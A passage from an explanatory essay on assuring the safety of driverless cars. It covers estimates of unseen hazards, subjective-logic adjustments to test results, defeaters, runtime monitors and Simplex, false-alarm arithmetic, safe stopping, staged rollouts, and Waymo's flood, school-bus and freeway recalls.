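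One example of a kind of surprise may not be enough to train or test the software on it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from conditions with no examples to those with fewer than some minimum number. The classic method can do this too. It estimates the total probability of the kinds seen exactly once as 2*N₂/N*, where *N₂* is the number of kinds seen twice. If 150 kinds appear twice, that adds 3%, and the company should expect 7% of surprises to be of kinds it has seen at most once.

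### How the estimate misleads

The next event must come from the same conditions as the records. Suppose the company collected all 10,000 in dry weather and then begins winter service, in which 10% of surprises happen in snow. If half of those are of new kinds, the true share is

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%,

more than twice the estimate. The 10,000 records contain no warning of this.

The estimate also depends on how the analysts define a kind. The 400 single cases might include a kangaroo, an escaped horse and a flock of geese. If the analysts file all three under "animal on the road", none of them is still a single case. If broad categories like this one reduce the number of single cases to 40, the estimate falls to 0.4%, although the road itself has not changed. If the analysts instead file every record by street and minute, all 10,000 are unique and the estimate is 100%.

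Analysts can sensibly group two records together if the same repair would deal with both, but they may not know whether it would until they have tried it. An assessor can ask two people to sort the same sample of records independently, then compare the resulting estimates. If one gets 1% and the other 10%, the company doesn't yet have a usable figure.

Records can also cluster, as near misses do. If one badly marked roadworks site produced 2,000 of the records, counting them together as one more case seen only once gives an estimate of 401/8,001, or 5%.

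Repairs cause a different problem. Once engineers fix one kind of failure, it stops occurring, so the failure log of a car under constant repair consists almost entirely of kinds that appear only once. The estimate then approaches 100% even if very few hazards are left. Analysts can avoid this by running all the recordings through one unchanged version of the software and counting that version's failures.

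The estimate covers only the kinds of surprise that the company's recording system can catch. Its most serious omission is surprises that the car doesn't detect. Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it was not trained for. If the software mistakes a person in a yellow raincoat for a road sign and nothing bad follows, the error goes unrecorded unless someone happens to review the video.

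### Unknown conditions in driving data

*Blind-Spot Mass* tests its measure on edge sensing, in which small devices process sensor data locally, and not on driving. According to the paper, researchers have studied unseen events widely in statistics and language modelling but less often connected them with the risks of deploying machine learning.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to detect unidentified triggering conditions from data. The method compares scenes with a model of the known triggering conditions. At a significance level of 5%, about 5 in 100 comparisons should look unusual by chance. If many more do, the method attributes the excess to a triggering condition missing from the model and adds one.

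This method separates chance variation from lack of knowledge, which a plain failure rate does not. Engineers can also use it to decide where to look, whereas Good–Turing gives only a total. But it can find a missing condition only if that condition left a trace in the recordings, so it cannot find anything the fleet has never encountered.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that a maker can record some events, such as an emergency reaction by the system or a driver taking over unexpectedly, only in cars that ordinary people drive. These recordings are among the most useful, but before release a company would have to apply Good–Turing to events recorded with its own trained drivers, who may provoke or prevent different surprises than customers would.

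*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the rule for when to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. To estimate that risk, they need to allow for simulator errors and for how effectively testing leads to repairs. The paper's models, which it describes as proofs of concept, use the probability of failure per scenario, but it also considers whether failures per trip would be a better measure. Trips are easier to compare with human driving but harder to test than scenarios. The choice also matters for counting kinds of surprise, because one trip can contain several surprises with a common cause.

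### Adjusting a test result for doubts about the evidence

A team can also be overconfident in the results of the tests it did run. Suppose a perception system passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, a success rate of 99.5% against a target of 98%. With that many tests, the margin is very unlikely to be due to chance. But people may have labelled some of the images wrongly, and the images may not represent the roads where the car will drive.

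Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use *subjective logic* to include such doubts. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* passes and *s* failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The uncertainty *u* shrinks as tests accumulate. The best single estimate of the success rate is usually *b* + *u*/2, which splits the uncertainty evenly between success and failure.

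The assessor then decides how far to trust the source of the result. If the trust is *t*, between 0 and 1, the calculation multiplies both belief and disbelief by *t* and moves what is left into uncertainty. Repeating this for a second doubt lowers the two again. Suppose the assessor gives the labels a trust of 0.99 and the choice of data a trust of 0.995. The estimate then falls from 99.5% to 98.76%:

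| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 99.5% |
| With doubts about the labels | 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 99.0% |
| With doubts about the data as well | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 98.76% |

With these trust values, the estimate is still above the target, but the lower end of its 95% interval falls below the target, to about 96%. The team ran 40,000 tests, but the interval is as wide as if it had run only about 130. More tests of the same sort would not help. With 4 million tests and the same failure rate, the estimate would still be 98.76%, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and the data. The team would do better to spend its money on checking the labels and data.

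The figure of 98.76% is misleadingly precise, however, because splitting the uncertainty evenly between success and failure is only a convention. Assigning all of it to failure would give 98.0%, and assigning all of it to success would give 99.5%. The trust values are also judgements, and using a single value spreads the doubt evenly over all the images. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that labelling errors can fall disproportionately on particular classes. If labellers make most of their mistakes on pedestrians at night, the true result is better than the estimate for daylight and worse for night.

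Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied the same logic to a network they trained to recognise German traffic signs. They imagined it as part of a motorway system that must return control to the driver at roadworks. The network recognised 470 of 480 images of construction signs, or 98%. With only 480 images, the 95% interval ran from 95.6% to 99.1%. They then allowed for errors in the network's confidence scores. This lowered the bottom of the interval to 94%, so they would assume no more than that for safety purposes.

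They also varied how much of the ODD the test images covered. The bottom of the interval dropped to 91% when the images covered 99% of the ODD, and to 70% when they covered 90%. In this calculation, a gap in coverage matters far more than the shortage of images.

One of these steps lowers trust in the count of hits and misses when the network's confidence estimates are poor. This may not be justified, because testers can count correctly even if the network misjudges its own confidence. Herd and Burton describe their work as preliminary and say that someone still has to check how well the intervals match the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the method is best used to compare doubts, since it shows which of them would change the decision.

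A related calculation covers what happens when the assumptions behind a test fail. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, combine three opinions: whether the assumptions hold, whether the system is safe when they do, and whether it is safe when they don't. In ordinary probabilities,

P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe if A) + P(not A) × P(safe if not A),

where *A* means that the assumptions hold. Suppose they hold 99% of the time and the system then succeeds 98.76% of the time. If it also succeeds in half the cases where they fail, the total is 98.3%. If it always fails in those cases, the total is 97.8%, which is below the target.

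Herd and colleagues equate failures outside the assumptions with ISO's unknown hazardous scenarios, but the two do not match exactly. In their traffic-sign example, the assumptions concern the camera and the weather. A construction sign half covered by a sticker violates none of them, yet the developers may never have thought of it. An assessor who relied on the formula alone would look for unknown hazards only where an assumption fails.

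### Writing down what would defeat a claim

An assessor can look for doubts that an assurance argument has missed by challenging its claims. For each claim, the assessor writes down a *defeater*, a statement that would undermine the claim if true, and then looks for evidence that the defeater is false. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes three kinds of defeater, which challenge the context in which the claim is meant to hold, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim.

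The table does this for the claim that the motorway system recognises construction signs well enough to hand over to the driver safely. The defeaters are invented.

| Part attacked | What would defeat the claim | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Some roadworks use a lit panel on a lorry and no fixed sign | Compare the ODD with the road authority's rules |
| Evidence | The 480 images show only a few different signs | Count the signs |
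| Evidence | Labellers left out the images that were hardest to read | Have a second team label the raw recordings |
| Inference | Dirt on the lens hides the same sign in every frame | Test with a dirty lens |
| Inference | The driver needs more time than the distance to the roadworks allows | Measure ordinary drivers |

The problem in the last row would invalidate the claim even if the network recognised every sign perfectly. Statistical analysis of the 480 images could not have revealed it.

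The assessor records the outcome of each check. Suppose the evidence rules out three of the five defeaters. Herd and Burton describe a scoring method by Goodenough and colleagues that expresses confidence as 3/5, the number eliminated over the number identified. They stress that this does not mean 60%. The two remaining defeaters may be the most serious, and a developer could raise the score to 8/10 by adding five that are easy to rule out. An assessor should therefore read the remaining defeaters and ignore the ratio.

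Keeping the record also helps counter confirmation bias. A developer who collects only supporting evidence can write a long safety case without considering a serious objection. A written defeater stays open until someone answers it. When the software or the city changes, the next assessor can check whether the old answer still applies.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an incident that shows the kind of gap assessors hope to find. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. If its safety case had claimed that pulling over after a collision reduces danger, "someone may be under the car" would have been a fairly obvious defeater,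 and assessors could have raised it without predicting how the person got there.

That defeater is easy to write in hindsight, so the case is weak evidence that assessors would have written it beforehand. In general, there is little evidence that the method finds real gaps. Herd and Burton demonstrate their calculations on a trained network, but they report no trial of whether assessors who write defeaters find more faults than assessors who don't. A fair trial could give two groups the same safety case with known flaws, ask only one group to write defeaters, and count the flaws each group finds in the same time. It should also count false alarms, because far-fetched objections take time away from serious ones.

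Until somebody runs such trials, an assessor can at least check whether the defeaters in a safety case had any effect. It is a good sign if a defeater turned out to be true and led the developers to change the design, narrow the ODD or withdraw a claim. If the developers ruled out every defeater at the first attempt, they probably chose easy ones.

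## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back during operation

Some hazards remain after any practical amount of testing, so a driverless car has to deal with them on the road. It has to detect that conditions are outside its limits, choose a response in time, and reach a state that is safe for its location. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed only about 86% of the time.

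A car travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs about 41 metres to brake to a stop. If the software takes half a second to recognise a danger and respond, the car travels another 9 metres, so the software must start recognising the danger from 50 metres away. If the software takes two seconds, that distance grows to 77 metres.

### Two kinds of monitor

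An ODD monitor checks current conditions against the written limits of the ODD. If the car can't measure a condition directly, the monitor uses a substitute, such as recent rainfall. Bad weather can interfere with these measurements. Waymo (2022) explains that wet roads create reflections in camera images, that fog and rain alter sensor data, and that droplets, dirt and ice can foul the sensors.

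An ODD monitor misses any condition that nobody wrote down. A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not need a list, because it looks for signs that an input differs from the training data. Engineers commonly build one in one of these ways:

- They use the network's own confidence and raise an alarm when it is low. This is cheap, but a network can be confident and wrong about something it has never seen.
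- They measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images.
- They train several networks and raise an alarm when the answers disagree. This works badly if the networks make the same mistakes, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with networks trained on the same pictures.

These methods all measure how unusual an input looks to the software, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the situation is. A bus with a strange advertisement on its side may set off an alarm even though it is harmless, while a street under half a metre of water may not set one off because it can look much like an ordinary wet street.

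It is also hard to say how well such detectors work when conditions change. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds that engineers typically manage physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar inputs. A detection rate applies only to scenes like those in the test, so an assessor should ask whether the developers chose the test scenes before or after building the detector.

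### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor that does well in tests can produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it detects 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are correct.

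A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught all 100 unfamiliar scenes, just under 1% of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

They could add a second monitor of the same quality and act only when both raise an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent, about 47% of the joint alarms are real, although the pair catches only 90 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the share of joint alarms that are real drops to about 8%.

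These percentages also change with the weather. In the table, 1 scene in 100 is unfamiliar during a storm. The last row assumes that the storm also affects the monitor, which now catches 70% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 10% of familiar ones.

| Conditions, per million scenes | Unfamiliar scenes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
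| Ordinary day | 100 | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Storm, monitor unaffected | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Storm, monitor affected | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 99,000 | 6.6% |

In the second row, an alarm is much more likely to be correct than on an ordinary day, but the monitor misses 100 times as many unfamiliar scenes. These numbers are all invented, but they show why a developer who reports a 95% detection rate should also report the false-alarm rate, how common unfamiliar scenes were in the test, and whether anyone repeated the test in bad weather.

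If a scene lasts ten seconds, the monitor raises an alarm about every 17 minutes on an ordinary day. Few people would ride in a car that stopped that often. Engineers can have the car respond mildly to a weak alarm, such as by slowing a little or leaving a larger gap, and save stronger responses for alarms that persist or that another sensor confirms.

### Assessing risk from moment to moment

To choose a suitable response, the car needs an estimate of the danger it is in. Engineers can do without this estimate by assuming the worst at all times, but that makes the car very slow. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) proposes that systems continuously estimate, during operation, the risk of their current situation and of what they intend to do next. They would also track their own abilities, such as how far their sensors can currently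 see, and plan within those limits.

Suppose a car can see 100 metres ahead on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and takes half a second to react. It can stop within the distance it sees from speeds up to about 122 km/h. In heavy rain, if it sees only 40 metres and the coefficient falls to 0.4, that limit drops to 57 km/h. A car that always assumed heavy rain would never exceed 57 km/h, while one that tracks the conditions can drive at the speed limit on dry days and slow down when it rains.

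Risk is harder to estimate when it depends on other people. A common measure is *time to collision*, the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car drives five metres behind a lorry and both travel at 100 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so this measure indicates no danger. Schneider and colleagues consider such physics-based measures insufficient because they leave out how road users interact. They want systems that imitate human reasoning about risk, for example with Bayesian networks that run fast enough to use while driving. They list two unsolved problems, finding the relevant risk factors and combining them into a criterion that separates safe situations from unsafe ones.

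### Simplex

A learned driving system is too complicated to verify fully, so engineers can pair it with a simple, verified controller. Danbing Seto and colleagues formalised this arrangement, called *Simplex*, in 1998. The learned system normally drives. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe if it took over, and switches to it just before that stops being true.

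Suppose the simple controller does nothing but brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it needs

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller once a stationary obstacle is less than 35.3 metres away. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which may try to drive straight at the obstacle, because the simple one takes over in time.

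The general condition is that the car stays in a *control-invariant set*. For every state *x* in the set, there must be at least one permitted command *u* that leads to another state in the set:

f(x, u) is in the set,

where *f* predicts the next state. If the engineers get *f* right, the car can stay in the set forever.

Schneider and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for systems with learned parts. They would base most of the safety argument on a final layer simple enough to assure by traditional means. The more complex layers should be good enough that the system ideally never needs the final layer.

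Simplex is an example of what Zheng and colleagues call *reactive* safety, which assumes that the system has already identified or can reliably infer what has gone wrong. This works well for a failed sensor, which the car can usually identify, but less well for a driver in the next lane who may be about to cut in.

Engineers increasingly use *proactive* methods, in which the car plans for several possible futures at once and drives so that each plan remains possible. For example, a car approaching a large puddle of unknown depth could slow early enough to either stop or turn into a side street, and choose once it has a better view. The car still needs a rule for when to commit to one plan. Zheng and colleagues use a 95% probability threshold as an example, and warn that the result depends on whether the probabilities are accurate.

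They limit both methods to "known unknowns", events whose form the engineers understand beforehand although they can't tell when one will happen.

### An experiment on faulty plans

Most monitors of this kind check for immediate dangers such as collisions, so they may accept a series of commands that are each safe but together lead the car somewhere it should not go. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that also predicts whether the car can still complete its trip.

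The tests used a simplified driving simulator in which the car had checkpoints to visit, zones to avoid and a limited fuel budget. Faults inserted into the high-level commands could make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or waste too much fuel. Each method was tested in 108 runs with the same traffic and faults. The new monitor simulates each command several steps ahead. If the simulated car breaks a rule, the monitor replaces the command with a cautious fallback that follows the lane and slows down.

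| Method | Trips completed | Faults detected | Runs that entered a forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor of trip rules, without prediction | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| New monitor, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The third row shows that detecting a fault doesn't help if the car detects it too late. The car completed 52% of trips when the new monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. Looking more than four steps ahead brought almost no further gain.

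The experiment reveals little about Simplex itself, because the version tested was not set up to check the budget, zones or checkpoints. The new monitor had exactly the rules that the inserted faults would break, so the experiment did not test how it performs in unfamiliar surroundings. On runs without faults, the new monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands when looking four steps ahead, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This irregular pattern suggests there were too few runs for a reliable false-rejection rate.

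Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs that failed despite the new monitor. The fallback started in all 30 but was not enough. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures and late or missing detection to only 9, so better detection alone would have left most of them in place. In 24 of the 30 runs, the car also violated the limits for safe driving.

### Waymo's flooded roads

A 2026 recall shows a similar problem in a real fleet. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), reports that on 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Floodwater swept the car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident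 in San Antonio.

Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier that month, according to KEDT's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt in either case.

Four days after the creek incident, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to the filing, the cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that may be impassable. The car had therefore detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better flood detector might have made no difference.

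The designers may have chosen this approach because most water on a fast road is shallow, and a car that stopped for every puddle would risk a crash from behind. The filing contains no explanation. Slowing is the right response to a puddle, but for deep water the car also needed a rule to stop if it could not establish that the lane was passable.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim restriction that narrowed the ODD. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, but it did not make the cars stop for deep water. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required an amended report describing it.

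### Floods after the restriction

Cars entered floods again a month later. On 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Waymo said one car needed recovery and the storm delayed "a handful" of others.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) includes an account by Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, whose 20-minute Waymo trip that day took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park until a member of staff reversed it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and got out by itself. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with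 more water, although cars were getting through the other lane, and staff had to reverse it again.

Knudsen's single account doesn't give the speed limits, so we can't tell from it whether the cars broke a restriction meant for faster roads. But it shows that the restriction was not enough to keep the fleet out of floodwater. The first stop is especially worrying because the fallback itself took the car into the water.

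Waymo explained that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash-flood advisory. Such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, but the explanation suggests that the system depended a good deal on some kind of warning. A weather forecast also does not predict a burst water main. The newspaper asked how a car would respond to such a flood, and Waymo did not answer.

In early May, a Waymo in Austin made the opposite mistake. It blocked a lane, apparently because of water on the road, while people in the next lane drove through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. If engineers make the cars stop more readily for water, they can expect fewer cars to end up in creeks but more to block lanes.

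### What a monitor can guarantee

A proof about a monitor always depends on assumptions. In the Simplex example, the proof assumed that the simple controller could brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the road is slippery and the controller manages only 3, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop but begins braking 35 metres from the obstacle, and hits it at about 50 km/h. This can happen even if the monitor and both controllers work exactly as designed, because the proof is correct only for a road with more grip.

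The car that assessed its own risk has the same weakness if it mistakes an icy road for a wet one.

Engineers can reduce this problem in several ways, each with a drawback. They can assume less grip, which makes the car slower on every journey. They can add a monitor that checks the assumption, for instance by watching for wheel slip, but the wheels slip only once the car is already on the ice. They can also give the monitor information that the driving software doesn't use, such as reports from the road authority or from cars ahead. That helps only if the same heavy rain doesn't disrupt both the monitor's information and the software's.

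Adding monitors to check other monitors doesn't solve the problem, because the last monitor still depends on unchecked assumptions. A developer can honestly claim that the car will stay safe under stated conditions and give evidence of how often those conditions hold, but can't honestly claim that the car will always detect when they don't.

This also limits what an assessor can conclude when a monitor raises no alarm. For example, a car sinking slowly into floodwater may keep a safe distance from every vehicle around it, and a monitor that checks only distances will then raise no alarm.

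### When stopping is dangerous

Many safety arguments end with the car coming to a stop. Engineers call the intended end state a *minimal risk condition*, a term used in the SAE standard that defines the levels of automation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the SAE definition. Without one, a company could describe almost any stop as safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he cites the robotaxis that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during the San Francisco power cut.

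The alarm calculation shows how much depends on where the car stops. Suppose that one in 20 unfamiliar scenes causes a crash if the car carries on, and that responding to an alarm always prevents that crash. Stopping in a traffic lane causes a crash once in 1,000 stops, and pulling over to a safe place once in 100,000. For the million scenes of the ordinary day, the expected number of crashes is:

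| Response to every alarm | Crashes caused by stopping | Crashes in unfamiliar scenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop in the lane | 10.1 | 0.25 | 10.3 |
| Pull over to a safe place | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With the same monitor, stopping in the lane doubles the number of crashes, while pulling over prevents more than 90% of them. During the storm in which the monitor still works normally, even stopping in the lane leads to only about 44 crashes, compared with 500 if the vehicle carries on. A fixed rule for choosing between stopping in the lane and carrying on would therefore be wrong on one of the two days.

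During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo on Oak Street stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water spouting from manholes. Stopping kept the car out of the water but blocked one of the only passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). A passenger elsewhere wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach the support staff.

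Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026) reports that the mayor counted at least five immobilised Waymos. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts. Testing that car's fallback on a dry street would not have revealed any problem.

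The safest response may therefore be not to set out. With more heavy rain forecast for the following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is a sensible precaution against a forecast storm, because cars in a depot can't block a junction or drive into a flood. For sudden floods, the company still needs cars that can recognise deep water, stop before it, and find somewhere to wait that is out of the way and won't flood.

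## Releasing in stages and acting on what goes wrong

An operator that can keep its cars in the depot during a storm can also keep them off freeways until it has evidence that they can drive there. It can expand or scale back a staged release, and it should decide beforehand what would justify each step, because a company that has already advertised freeway rides has a strong reason to interpret doubtful results favourably.

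### Planning the stages

The table sketches a plan for an imaginary robotaxi company that wants to add freeways to a city service. All the limits are invented.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What the company watches | When it goes back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver aboard | Simulated and track tests of merging, breakdowns and closed lanes | Occasions when the driver had to prevent harm | Any such occasion that engineers cannot explain |
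| No driver, employees as passengers, one city | 1,000 closed lanes passed without entering one | Entries into closed lanes, hard braking, late lane changes | One entry into a closed lane |
| Public rides in one city | Three months at the previous stage, and a rehearsal with the highway patrol | The same, plus reports from police and road crews | One entry into a closed lane |
| Public rides in several cities | A check of how each new city signs and cones its closures | The same, for each city and software version separately | One entry, with a review of every city |

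The requirement in the second row is a number of closed lanes rather than miles, because most freeway miles contain no closed lane. Even so, if the car encounters 1,000 closed lanes and enters none, the zero-failure rule shows only that it enters fewer than about one in 330.

A company will usually miss a rare problem during a small stage, because finding it takes about the same total number of miles however the company divides them into stages.

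Starting with a small fleet gives a company more time to react. Suppose the full fleet would enter a closed lane about once every five days. If engineers need ten days to understand an entry and respond, that fleet will enter about two more closed lanes in the meantime, while a fleet a tenth of the size will probably enter none. A company can get most of this protection at any fleet size if it is willing to stop all freeway driving on the day of the first entry.

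### Indicators tied to a claim

UL 4600, the safety standard that recommends adding up risks, also calls for developers to keep checking the safety case after release. They do this with *safety performance indicators*, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, and the developers have to find out why, even if nobody was hurt.

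Suppose the claim is that the car enters fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. The indicator is the number of entries divided by the number of closed lanes encountered. A crash rate would be a poor substitute, since a car can drive through many empty work zones before it hits anyone. UL 4600 lets developers choose the indicators and thresholds, so an assessor has to check that the important claims have indicators and that the thresholds are not too lenient.

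A threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a company expects two late lane changes a month near closures and investigates if it sees six or more. If the true rate is still two, chance alone will trigger an investigation in 1.7% of months. If an update triples the rate to six, the company has a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance within two. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms, and a company with 20 such indicators already gets one about every three months.

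The company also needs a way to count events that the car does not recognise, such as driving into a work zone that the software failed to identify. It can compare the car's recorded route with the road authority's list of closures, and it can collect reports from police, passengers and road crews, which do not depend on the car's sensors.

### A software update and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus ends these signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

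Waymo's software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before.

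Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing an increase in such events. The company began sending out a correction on 5 November, 44 days after the first known event, and finished on 17 November. In December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, which for Waymo means a software update and a report to the government. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

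Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible feature, and the new predictions may have been better on average. The danger came from the combination. A team that retested only the part it had changed could have found an improvement and released it. After an update, a team should therefore repeat at least these tests:

- those of the changed part;
- those of every function that uses its output, which here includes the priority-vehicle feature;
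- a reconstruction of every past failure;
- a random sample of the remaining tests, to catch connections that nobody wrote down.

Simulation makes most of this cheap, at least for conditions in which someone has checked the simulator.

A test also has to last long enough. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly for the bus, so they would often have passed a test that ended when they stopped. Waymo later filed a recall for a similar fault, in which a car stopped for an officer's hand signal but did not always stay stopped.

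A gradual rollout can reveal such faults sooner if half the fleet keeps the old release for a few weeks in the same city. If both releases were equally likely to pass a stopped bus, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the first six violations all involved the new one.

### Did the school-bus remedy work?

According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin school district had listed 19 violations by late 2025 and said at least five happened after the update. In one of the 19, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Because the update reached the fleet over 12 days, an assessor would need to know which version each car was running when it passed the bus.

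Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining another case from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

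That doesn't prove the update did nothing, because the period after it was much longer. The 12 citations came in about eight weeks, or 1.5 a week. If the rate had then fallen to 0.4 a week over 40 weeks of school, there would have been 16 more. Most violations would have come after the update even though the rate had dropped by almost three quarters. Fleet growth would also raise the later total.

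To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and what caused each later violation, since some may come from a different fault. Waymo has maintained that its cars now do better around school buses than human drivers, and its safety board looked at how often people pass the buses illegally. This comparison matters for the total risk, but every later violation still contradicts a claim that the car stays stopped until the bus has finished.

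### Freeway service from permission to recall

Waymo introduced freeway rides slowly. In March 2024, a California regulator allowed it to carry passengers at up to 65 mph in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, and Waymo promised a "careful and incremental" expansion, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Public freeway rides began 20 months later, in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Waymo added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

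The first failures Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's field safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee stopped freeway driving again the next day. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and lights while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

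Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in that position.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began updating the cars on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and finished the update on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a secondary source, gives 29 July for Phoenix. The later dates may refer to public rides and the earlier one to driving without passengers, but none of the accounts explains the difference.

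### The autumn of 2026

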